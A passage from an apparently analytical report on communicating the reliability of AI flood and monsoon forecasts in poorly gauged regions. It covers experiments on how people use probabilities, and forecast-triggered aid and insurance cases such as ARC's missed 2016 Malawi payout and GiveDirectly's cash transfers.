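Google could send intervals from the probability distributions its river model already produces. For an ungauged river, it would probably have to widen them, based on errors at similar rivers. Widening an interval also changes the forecast probability of a flood. In the earlier example, doubling the length of the upper tail raised that probability from 9% to 29%. An aid programme that pays out at 25% would then start paying because data were missing, even though the weather had not changed.

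A service that gives an interval should also give the reason for its width, because the reason affects what users should decide. Waiting until tomorrow will narrow an interval that is wide because a storm's track is uncertain, but it won't help if the interval is wide because the river has no gauge.

Referring users to the national service tells them who may know more. Google Research offers its forecasts as support for national services and displays official alerts that arrive in a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol. Harrigan and colleagues stress that GloFAS is not designed to replace local systems, but note that many parts of the world have no local or national forecast of river flow. In those places, users may be referred to an agency with no forecast of its own. The referral can still help if the agency knows when a dam will release water or has an observer who reads the river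 level each morning.

| Signal | What the user learns about this place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's flag | Whether the forecast is verified | "False" can mean failed or untested |
| GloFAS's skill layer | How many days ahead GloFAS can predict its own reconstruction | The reconstruction may not match the river |
| Google's population cutoff | Whether a flash flood forecast exists | No grading among the places covered |
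| Wider interval | How far the outcome may be from the forecast | Nobody can check the width without local outcomes |
| Referral | Who may know more | The national service may have no forecast |

### What a fuller signal would contain

A fuller signal would show what evidence the forecast rests on, how well it performed in the most local test available, and when it is likely to fail. Some services already publish when their forecasts are likely to fail. Google warns that its flash flood model cannot predict floods from failed dams or levees. It also warns that its satellite maps of current flooding may miss water in dense woods and cities, and it usually removes an image after 72 hours.

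The table shows such a signal for a hypothetical bridge over a seasonal river in the Sahel with a 2,400 km² catchment. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Status | Not tested against measured flow, because the river has no gauge |
| Evidence base | Nearest training gauge 310 km away, on another river; nearest regularly reporting rain gauge 140 km away |
| Warning level | 5-year flood in the model's own simulation, not a measured height |
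| Local test | Model simulated 14 floods since 2016; satellite images exist for 4 of them and show flooding in 3 |
| Test at 40 similar withheld gauges, one day ahead | 35% of 5-year floods had a warning; 30% of warnings were right; 90% intervals contained 72% of yearly peaks |
| Same test at all withheld gauges | 48% of floods had a warning; 45% of warnings were right; 90% intervals contained 86% of yearly peaks |
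| Known failure conditions | Releases from a dam 60 km upstream; storms that raise and lower the river within a day |
| Who may know more | National hydrological service, which has an observer 25 km downstream |
| Valid for | Model version 2, reviewed March 2026 |

An aid agency can use this to decide how much weight to give a warning. At similar rivers, 30% of warnings were right, compared with 45% at all the test rivers, and the stated intervals were clearly too narrow. Forecasts for the bridge could be even less reliable if those similar rivers have rain gauges nearby. The satellite result is mildly encouraging, but it covers only floods that the model simulated, not those it missed.

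Google or ECMWF could fill in much of such a table automatically for every forecast point, using gauge locations, catchment attributes and existing held-out tests. The entries for the dam and the observer are harder to fill in, because national services often hold that information. National services can also supply the local test. According to PreventionWeb, the Czech hydrometeorological institute, CHMI, helped establish that Google's model gave forecasts comparable to those of models tuned to local rivers. That result is useful in Czechia, which has the gauges to produce it, but provides little evidence about a river in the Sahel.

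A phone alert has room for only a line or two. For the bridge, it could read: "This river has no gauge. On similar rivers, about 3 in 10 warnings were followed by a flood." The data feed could carry more detail, starting with a status field with separate values for a passed check, a failed check, a check that was impossible and a missing model.

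## How people read and use stated uncertainty

A flood forecast can state both the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance that a river will pass its warning level, and how well founded that estimate is. The same 70% could come from a model tested for decades on the Rhine or from one that nobody has checked within 300 kilometres of the river being forecast.

### The chance and the evidence behind it

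The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence for a finding. A forecaster using both scales could describe a flood on an ungauged river as "likely, with low confidence".

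Most tests of whether readers understand the scales cover only the likelihood terms. David Budescu and co-workers found that people without a key to the terms read them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Astrid Kause and co-workers came closer to testing both scales in a 2022 survey of scientific experts. The experts gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the IPCC defines the term the same way in both cases. Widening the range is a reasonable response to lower confidence, but it shows that even experts don't treat the scales as fully separate. Similar tests with farmers or people living on flood plains are hard to find.

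Readers can also mistake a high probability for a reliable forecast. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, reviewed 327 studies of how people use probabilities in messages about risk. Several found that people judge a forecast as more accurate when its stated probability is higher, so a 70% chance of sun seems more accurate than a 30% chance of rain. A 10% flood forecast from a well-tested model might therefore seem less trustworthy than an 80% forecast from an untested one.

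A warning can be worth acting on even when its reliability is low. Suppose it costs a family $20 to move its cattle, and a flood would kill animals worth $200. Moving them saves money on average if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The family should therefore move the cattle if floods follow three in ten warnings on similar rivers, but not if they follow only 7%, as Li and colleagues found for 10-year floods under their stricter rules. To decide, the family needs to know roughly how often warnings come true, which it can't learn from a statement that the forecast is "less reliable here".

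### Do people decide better with probabilities?

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a computer game to test how people use stated uncertainty. In one experiment, 304 students managed a town's roads through 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 of virtual money on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting cost less on average than risking the penalty when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students who played well could win a few real dollars.

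All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw advice on whether to salt, which a computer calculated from the same probabilities. In half of the game, the forecasts had twice the usual error. The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The losses are daily averages compared with the best possible decisions, and the students rated their trust from 1 to 5.

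| Forecast | Avoidable loss, accurate forecasts | Avoidable loss, poor forecasts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students who saw probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, while advice alone made no significant difference. Their response to worse forecasts is the most relevant result for under-observed regions. On a set of days when salting was the right choice, students with probabilities salted more often as the error grew (72% of the time, up from 64%), while students without them salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The larger error had raised the chance of freezing, which only the students with probabilities could see.

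The probabilities in the game were calibrated, even when the temperature forecasts were poor. Nobody can guarantee calibrated probabilities for an ungauged river, and the experiment did not test how people fare when the stated probabilities are miscalibrated.

However, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. A low percentage can make people feel safe even when they should act, which matters for floods because the chance of a severe one is usually low. In a later experiment, students who saw both advice and probabilities made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature, but they did not salt significantly more often at these low probabilities.

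The order of the forecasts also mattered. For students who saw the poor forecasts first, probabilities no longer improved decisions. These students also trusted the later, accurate forecasts less than students who saw the accurate ones first (2.4 compared with 2.9). If people react similarly outside the laboratory, users may be slow to notice improvements in a service that starts in a new region with poor forecasts.

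Nearly all the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed on whether probabilities help people found that they improved decisions, trust or understanding. The published version of the review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds the condition that forecasters present the probabilities well. People often have difficulty knowing what a percentage refers to. Many cannot explain a 30% chance of rain as forecasters define it, but in one study the vast majority could when the accepted answer was that 30% of simulations predict rain. People also tend to think an event is more likely towards the end of a forecast period, so a family told there is a 40% chance of flooding this week may wait too long to prepare.

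### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Joslyn and LeClerc's probabilities described the chance of an event. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people on something closer to the second message, which is doubt about an existing estimate.

In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

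| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The numerical range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, while the verbal statement of uncertainty reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the verbal statement, but had no significant effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment asked 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about a reported unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

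A likely reason for the difference is that readers of the verbal statement had to guess how large the error might be. The range in the unemployment text was only about 5% either side, but people who read "somewhat higher or lower" may have imagined a much wider one. Ripberger and colleagues report that Howe and co-workers (2019) similarly found that broad admissions such as "it is impossible to ever know for sure" can undermine trust in forecasts.

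Lower trust in a number can be appropriate, since people should trust a poor estimate less than a good one. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range around the unemployment figure did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. This suggests that readers find it hard to judge the quality of an estimate from its range. If people read flood forecasts in the same way, a wider prediction interval for an ungauged river may not alert them that the forecast is less reliable unless they can also see the usual width. In the third experiment, adding the word "estimated" did not make the number seem any less certain either.

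The statistics described the present or recent past, and the participants had nothing to lose by misjudging them. Someone who has to leave home because of a forecast may react differently.

### False alarms

Forecasters worry that people will ignore a warning if they are told it is unreliable. But if a service doesn't tell people that most of its warnings are false, they may find out for themselves.

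LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how false alarms affect decisions in another version of the road-salting game. They recruited 388 students and reduced the penalty to $5,000, so salting was worth its cost when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. All but a control group received advice on when to salt, and some also saw the chance of freezing. Depending on the group, the advice was to salt when that chance was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, which changed the share of false alarms.

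| Advice to salt from | False alarms, % of advice to salt | Daily cost, advice only | Daily cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Fewer false alarms increased trust somewhat. But raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30%, which a service might do to protect its credibility, had no significant effect on decisions, trust or how often students followed the advice. Adding the probability to advice given at the 20% threshold improved decisions and made students more likely to follow the advice. Salting every day would have cost $1,000 a day. On average, only students who saw probabilities did better than that, and only when the advice threshold was 20% or higher.

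This is fairly good evidence that telling people the chance of an event reduces the harm from false alarms. It is weaker evidence that false alarms matter little, because the share of warnings that were false varied only between 53% and 68%. For Google's first model, the share of 10-year flood warnings that were false is within this range under Google's own scoring rules, but far above it under Li and colleagues' stricter ones.

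Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in parts of the United States with more false tornado warnings were less likely to protect themselves. But Earl Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations suggested that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would do so again.

Floods also give people far fewer chances to learn than the salting game. Consider the invented bridge in the Sahel, where the similar rivers had warnings for 35% of 5-year floods and 30% of the warnings were right. At those rates, a village would receive a warning about once every four years. Of the villages that received two in a decade, 49% would have experienced only false alarms, even though the warnings were worth acting on for a family with cattle. People in these villages cannot judge the warnings from their own experience, so a service has a good reason to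 tell them its record on similar rivers.

### Who took part in the experiments?

LeClerc and Joslyn's participants were students at one American university. Van der Bles and colleagues used mostly British statistics and, in one experiment, a national British sample. None of these experiments was designed to recruit people in a low-income country. Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies and judged samples partly by whether they represented the US population. There seems to be no published count of participants in low-income countries across those studies. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), which summarises earlier reviews of risk communication, found a bias towards North American and European studies. The 175 articles covered by *The economic value of weather forecasts* also come mainly from high-income countries.

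In a 2001 experiment by Anthony Patt, farmers in Zimbabwe chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or dry year and received small cash rewards. Most had little formal training in mathematics, but their choices improved over several rounds. This suggests that a lack of schooling is not the main barrier to using probabilities, although a wheel shows the odds much more clearly than a text message does.

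### Farmers and the monsoon

The best field evidence comes from India, where Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry studied how farmers responded to the government's seasonal rainfall forecasts (*Forecasting Profitability*, 2013). Farmers invested more at planting time when the forecast was favourable. This response was stronger in areas where the forecasts had more skill, and there was no response where they had none.

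These farmers apparently adjusted to how reliable the forecasts were in their area without a label to tell them. They had an advantage over people who receive flood warnings, because a seasonal forecast comes every year and everyone sees how much rain falls. Farmers who receive forecasts from a new AI system have no past forecasts from that system to compare with the rainfall.

#### A trial in Telangana

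*The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. The researchers gave households in 100 villages a forecast, more than a month ahead, of when the monsoon would begin, and compared them with households in 100 villages that received no forecast. The other 50 villages were offered insurance.

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Global Issues' *Indias Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) reports that the institute's model produces a probability for each possible date, and that the researchers reduced these probabilities to a date range farmers could easily understand. The message said the monsoon was "likely to start over Telangana between June 11th and June 19th" and predicted a dry spell until 29 June, followed by continuous rain. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather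 Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, quotes the message without any percentage.

Farmers who received the forecast ended up with expectations 27% closer to the forecast date than farmers in the comparison villages. What they did depended on what they had expected before:

| The forecast was | Land under cultivation | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
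| Later than the farmer expected | 22% less | Less likely to add a new crop |
| About as expected | No change | No change in crops |
| Earlier than the farmer expected | 21% more | More likely to grow a cash crop |

Food consumption per person rose by 7%. The effects on profit are less certain, because severe floods hit the area and the expected pattern appeared only when the researchers left out the affected farmers.

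The forecast proved accurate that year, so the trial shows the benefit of a correct forecast. J-PAL reports that the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, but in only about 73% of years in a test covering five decades. If its true success rate were 73%, ten correct years in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The model may have improved, or the ten-year run may have been luck. A farmer who is told "ten out of ten" would probably trust the forecast more than one who is told "about three out of four". The trial did not compare such statements. It also did not measure how much farmers lose when the forecast is wrong, or whether they listen to it the next year.

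#### Texts to 38 million people

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. A team led by the University of Chicago had tested several models against past monsoons and chosen two, Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, and ECMWF's AIFS. The team blended the two models' forecasts with historical rainfall data from the India Meteorological Department (University of Chicago, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*).

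The 2025 monsoon was a hard test because it reached southern India very early, then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who sowed at the first rain could have lost the seedlings. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that both AI models predicted this pattern in forecasts started on 20 May and improved on the reference forecast by most measures. These results cover one unusual season, and the scores are for each model separately, not for the blended forecast that farmers received.

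The same paper describes the texts as "calibrated probabilistic onset forecasts". According to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025), the non-profit led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. It is less clear how the final texts expressed the probabilities. In the ministry's telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. Some might have done so anyway, so these figures can't show how much the forecasts contributed.

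The programme is also weak evidence about places without measurements. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) acknowledges IMD for publishing 125 years of rain-gauge data. A country with ten reporting stations could send the same kind of text messages but could not check their probabilities against such a record.

In May 2026 IMD launched its own system, which combines AI with physical weather models. Every Wednesday it issues probabilistic forecasts for up to four weeks ahead, covering 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) across 15 states and one union territory (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The forecasts reach farmers through the agriculture ministry's digital services.

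A few weeks later, IMD's separate forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala failed. IMD had given a margin of error of four days, but the monsoon arrived about five days after the end of that margin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026), an editorial that mentions farmers' concern about the sowing season. One miss does not show that the margin was too narrow, but farmers cannot tell whether a miss is unusual when the margin has no stated probability. A survey of how farmers treated IMD's later forecasts that season could help fill the gap left by the Telangana trial.

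### The label nobody has tested

No study seems to have tested whether people act differently when a forecast is labelled as less reliable in their area. Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande ran a randomised trial in Bihar in which local volunteers helped spread Google's flood alerts, but it tested the delivery of alerts, not reliability labels. A comparable trial of flood alerts in Bangladesh is hard to find.

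The existing evidence favours a label with numbers. A vague label such as "low confidence" resembles the verbal statements that reduced trust the most, and it doesn't help a family weigh moving its cattle against the risk of losing them. The alert suggested earlier for the bridge in the Sahel gives the family a figure to use, because it includes the fact that about 3 in 10 warnings on similar rivers were correct. It also prepares people for false alarms. The main risk is that some people will treat 3 in 10 as too low to act on, as many students did with a 20% chance of freezing. Adding advice, such as "move animals to high ground now", might help, although it did not solve that problem in the salting game.

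A trial could randomly assign villages to one of four versions of an alert: a plain warning, a warning with a vague caution, one with the forecast's record on similar rivers, or one with both that record and advice. Researchers would then count how many households moved animals or stored food, and repeat the count at the next warning to see whether a false alarm had changed their behaviour. With one warning every four years or so, 400 villages would produce only about 90 village warnings a year, many of them from the same storms. Researchers could test the wording more quickly on forecasts of heavy rain or of a river level that is passed several times each season, although people may take more risks when the threat is smaller.

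## Payments and aid released automatically by a forecast

Managers of some aid programmes and insurance contracts set a threshold before the season, such as a 40% chance of a flood, and release money when a forecast or an index crosses it. This leaves much less room for judgement than a warning does, since a family that receives a warning can still look at the river before deciding what to do. Help arrives faster and is harder for officials to delay, but a model's errors lead directly to wrong payments.

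Forecast-triggered aid, often called anticipatory action, pays before most of the damage happens. Index insurance usually pays afterwards, based on a measurement or model result that stands in for the loss. A drought policy might pay when estimated rainfall is below a set level, without anyone inspecting a field. Basis risk is the insurers' term for the gap between the index and the real loss.

*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an early case of basis risk in Malawi, where a four-year scheme used a drought index averaged over the whole country. The scheme never paid out, despite droughts, because good rain in one part of the country always offset drought in another. If half a country gets 50% of its normal rain and the other half gets 130%, the average is a near-normal 90%.

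### When is it worth acting?

Suppose early action costs C and prevents losses of B if a flood follows. B is only the avoidable loss, since moving cattle does not save the house. If the chance of a flood is p, acting gains pB − C on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / B

This cost–loss rule gave the 10% threshold for the family that could spend $20 to save $200 worth of cattle.

Suppose an agency can spend $100,000 to help a district store food and move animals, which prevents $400,000 of losses if a flood comes. It should act when the chance of a flood is above 25%. In each of ten seasons the forecast gives a 40% chance, so the agency acts every time. The table compares the average results if the forecast is calibrated and if the real chance is only 15%.

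| Over ten seasons | Real chance 40% | Real chance 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 4 | 1.5 |
| Total spending | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Spending in seasons without a flood | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Losses prevented | $1,600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net result | $600,000 gain | $400,000 loss |

Overconfidence can also leave people without help. If the agency has money for only four actions, it will spend it all in the first four seasons, when it can expect 0.6 floods. The other 0.9 expected floods will come after the money has run out. If the forecast instead stated 15% when the true probability was 40%, the agency would never act, and about four floods would arrive with no early help.

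The agency would find it hard to discover the error from its own experience. The probability of exactly two floods in ten seasons is 28% if the real chance of a flood each season is 15%, and 12% if it is 40%.

Cash aid makes the loss from a false alarm harder to calculate because families keep the money. The loss is whatever good the money would have done elsewhere, or in a later season when a flood does come.

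*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez) describes a method for setting triggers that the Uganda Red Cross piloted with GloFAS forecasts. The method chooses a trigger probability for each action based on how often the organisation is willing to act "in vain" and how long the action lasts. If stored food lasts 30 days, for example, a flood on day 20 still justifies having stored it. In the simulations in *Socio-meteorology* (2021), losses depended more on the warning threshold when predictions were less accurate.

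### Malawi's missing payout

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, offers governments drought insurance through an affiliated company. Its model, Africa RiskView, estimates the effects of a drought from satellite rainfall data, without a weather forecast. It calculates whether a reference crop got enough water, uses data on household vulnerability to estimate how many people a shortfall affects, and converts that number into the cost of helping them.

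Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season. Reeves reports that the policy would pay if the model estimated more than 1.39 million people affected and a response cost above $58.58 million. Malawi would then receive a share of the excess cost, up to $30 million.

The season brought long dry spells, high temperatures and short periods of heavy rain. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), funded by UK aid, gives two figures for the model's mid-season estimate of how many people the drought would affect, 2 million and 4 million. After heavy rain late in the season, the estimate fell to 20,594, about 1.5% of the number needed for a payout. Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, a government assessment supported by UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid.

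#### The wrong maize

Malawian members of the technical group that had adapted the model refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they could see. ARC and some of these officials visited three districts in April and May and confirmed the discrepancy. ARC then hired a consultant from a Malawian agricultural research centre, who studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September.

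African Risk Capacity (2016) announced the explanation in November. Malawi's version of the model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but farmers had increasingly switched to maize that takes 90. A three-week dry spell hit the faster-growing maize while it was flowering, and the rain that followed came too late to save it. In the model, the slower-growing maize could still benefit from that rain.

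The satellite rainfall agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, so more weather stations would probably not have prevented the mistake. The model lacked current information about farming, some of which was available within the government. That part of the government expected El Niño, so it had advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and supplied the seed to about 1.8 million people.

After ARC changed the crop used as an input to its model, the estimate rose to about 2 million people, and ARC's insurance company issued an amended policy that paid about $8.1 million. ARC maintained that the model was sound and the input was wrong. VOA reports that ARC rejected ActionAid's findings.

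e-Pact considered the maize assumption a significant cause but doubted that it explained the whole failure. The consultant had found low yields in both fast and slow varieties. More than half of the farmers surveyed said heat had made the dry spells worse, and the model did not include temperature. It had also used an average growing period for three types of maize, so its assumption may have been less wrong than ARC's statement implies. According to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis found that changing the maize would increase the number of people affected, but not enough to trigger a payout. The final correction fits the 2016 drought, but ARC made it after the outcome was known, so it is weak evidence that the model will be right next time.

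#### What the delay cost

Malawi planned on receiving a payout in May 2016 and starting food distribution by August. The money came in January 2017, eight months late. Meanwhile, the government was trying to raise over $300 million elsewhere. By May 2016, maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for that time of year.

Poor households bore much of the harm from the delay. Women farmers in two districts told Reeves that some women had turned to sex work to buy food for their children, and that village savings groups in the worst-hit district had run out of money. A prompt payout would not have prevented most of this hardship, because $8.1 million was only 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. But it could have bought food when people needed it. By January, the government planned to put $3.1 million of the payout into refilling the national grain reserve and the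 rest into cash transfers and food distribution.

The payout might also have been much larger. The policy's thresholds imply a response cost of $42 per affected person, so helping 2 million people costs about $84 million. That is $26 million above the threshold, and Malawi received a little under a third of this excess. For the government's count of 6.5 million people, the same share of the excess would have exceeded the $30 million maximum. The two counts are not strictly comparable, however, since the government's also included people who were hungry because of earlier floods, high prices and other problems.

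Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. Kenya paid $9 million a year for two years without a payout, did not renew, and then suffered a drought that would have triggered one. Mauritania paid about $1.4 million for its first policy, received $6.3 million in January 2015, and gave 50,000 households rice and oil from April to July.

Malawi later returned to ARC. It divided one policy by region, which reduces the earlier scheme's averaging problem, and received at least $14.2 million, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. Another policy paid $11.2 million in August 2024 after an El Niño drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

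### Mali's flood trigger

The Mali Red Cross releases aid when an upstream river gauge passes its 5-year flood level. The water takes up to four days to travel downstream, which gives time to help people prepare. The Red Cross used this trigger in September 2022 and reached 1,000 people, according to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Final Report* (2024). A gauge measures water already in the river, so this method can't give a longer warning, but a model that includes forecast rain might.

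In *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compared Mali's trigger with GloFAS version 4 and Google's forecasts on the Niger and Senegal rivers. They calculated the share of floods that each system detected and the share of its alarms that were false, for several lead times and flood sizes. GloFAS and Google had similar skill in areas that flood often, and both were good enough to use more than four days ahead. In the preprint, which also includes GloFAS version 3, they conclude that Mali could plan early action with seven days' notice and cover a larger area.

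This result is encouraging but limited to places with frequent floods, where researchers also have the most events to test, so it provides little evidence about a tributary that floods once in 20 years.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on what counts as a flood. Kuipers and colleagues used both river measurements and records of damage, including newspaper reports. An earlier study of GloFAS version 3.1, *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS with streamflow observations* (van den Homberg, Ficchi and colleagues, 2022), found good scores up to ten days ahead at 8 of the 15 gauges with enough data. When the forecasts were checked against damage records, the false-alarm rate was too high, even at some stations where detection was good.

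Some of those false alarms may have been real floods, because the damage records lacked precise dates and places. If the records put a correctly forecast flood in the wrong week or district, it counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Van den Homberg and colleagues concluded that the Red Cross could set triggers for longer lead times only where it had enough past river measurements, which rules out most ungauged rivers.

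### Cash before the flood

The strongest evidence on early payments comes from a randomised trial in Adamawa, north-eastern Nigeria, in 2022. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, gave 1,450 households in six communities about $400 each. A randomly chosen half received the money on 27 and 28 July, after flood forecasts crossed a threshold, and the rest received it on 7 November, after the flood.

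Google's charitable arm funded the trial, but the trigger did not use Google's flood forecasts. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting before disaster strikes* (2023) describes a system that combined satellite information, local knowledge and data from Nigerian agencies. The forecasts also drew on GloFAS, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

Households paid early took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and evacuating. They also invested more in livestock and farm equipment, and were less likely to cut meals, borrow or sell assets. By December, however, the two groups had similar food security and well-being.

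The International Food Policy Research Institute, a project partner, analysed the data. The International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the later group received its money about two months later than planned because the floods lasted so long. These households had only about a month to invest it before the final survey, which may exaggerate the advantage of early payment. The trial is good evidence about the value of early cash, but it hardly tests the trigger because it covers a single season, in which a flood did follow the forecast.

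In 2024 the IRC added Google's forecasts to its trigger for 3,000 households in Adamawa. Diaz and Royz, in *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*, quote an IRC specialist as saying that the IRC is extending the approach to northern Kenya, which had no flood forecasts before. A place without earlier forecasts may also lack the river records needed to choose a threshold.

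#### GiveDirectly in Kogi

In 2024, GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts for payments in Kogi, further down the Niger. JBA Global Resilience converted the forecasts into flood maps, and the charity planned to pay when the maps showed at least 20% of a community's area flooding. Staff compared the forecasts daily with residents' reports of water levels.

*How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) reports that the charity paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October, and another 1,400 on 24 October, after identity checks had delayed their payments. Its summary, however, says that more than 4,600 people received $105 before the peak. The early payments came 15 to 53 days before the peak, but Google forecasts only seven days ahead, so the trigger must have responded to an earlier rise in the river, not to a forecast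 of the peak.

*From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes what seem to be the same payments, but dates them to 2025 and attributes them to forecasts from Nigeria's hydrological agency. GiveDirectly's account mentions that agency only as a source of data on the peak and local knowledge for choosing communities.

Satellite images, surveys and a report by the International Organization for Migration confirmed that all 53 target communities flooded, which supports GiveDirectly's choice of communities. The evidence that the cash helped is weaker, because it comes from the charity's own surveys, which had no comparison group. The share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%, but by then the flood had ended and they had also received a second payment of $210.

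GiveDirectly also used Google's forecasts in Bangladesh, where it paid families along the Jamuna River before the flood of July 2024. It set triggers for individual villages, whereas aid programmes there usually set them for whole districts. Triggers for smaller areas help GiveDirectly avoid paying people whose homes stay dry, but they require more accurate forecasts.

#### A false alarm and a miss

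When Cyclone Freddy made landfall for the second time, a Google model forecast dangerous river levels in Mozambique, and GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in total. The charity has acknowledged that severe floods never reached those villages and that some nearby villages it had not enrolled were flooded.

The error occurred even though Google had checked the model against 50 years of official river measurements. Rain can flood a village directly even if the river stays within its banks, and small differences in elevation can determine which villages flood. The money still went to people in poverty, 90% of whom had survived a significant flood in the previous year. But the charity could not pay people in the villages that needed the money most, because it had not registered anyone there.

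### Safeguards

An agency with two forecasts can pay only if both predict a flood, or pay if either does. Suppose floods come in 20 of 100 seasons, and each system detects 60% of them but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other seasons. The table uses the earlier figures of $100,000 for each action and $400,000 of losses prevented, and assumes the two systems make independent errors.

| Pay if | Floods with early help | False alarms | Net benefit |
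|---|---|---|---|
| One system predicts a flood | 12 | 8 | $2.8 million |
| Both systems predict a flood | 7 | 1 | $2.1 million |
| Either system predicts a flood | 17 | 15 | $3.5 million |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but here it is the worst rule because people get no help in so many floods. It would work better for an expensive action, such as evacuating a town.

Because Google's model and GloFAS both use ECMWF's weather forecasts, combining them would probably help less than the table suggests. A useful second source needs to check the part of the forecast most likely to be wrong. In Malawi, another satellite rainfall product would probably have confirmed the low estimate, but a survey of the maize varieties farmers had planted could have exposed the error before the drought revealed it.

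Local people can provide this kind of check. GiveDirectly says residents' reports helped it catch early floods that Google's forecasts alone might have missed. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026), a paper on flash floods in Bangladesh, recommends human review of borderline alerts because a false alarm can make farmers harvest too early, while a premature all-clear leaves them exposed. But if review takes two days, a seven-day forecast leaves only five for payments and preparation. Review also brings back the discretion that automatic triggers are meant to limit, so an agency should decide in advance who can confirm or stop a payment and by when.

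A trigger will still miss some disasters, and a contract can provide for a payment when it does. Malawi's policy had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay, and ARC had no fund for basis risk. Reeves argues that insurance schemes for individual farmers have shown that both the procedure and the fund are essential. According to Reeves, Germany, one of ARC's main funders, opposed setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. A second trigger in the contract would avoid such negotiations. For instance, the contract could require a fixed payment if the official food assessment in May counts more than 3 million people in need but the index has not triggered a payout. The Nigerian trial suggests that late payments are still worth making, since households paid after the flood ended up with about the same food security as those paid before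 it.

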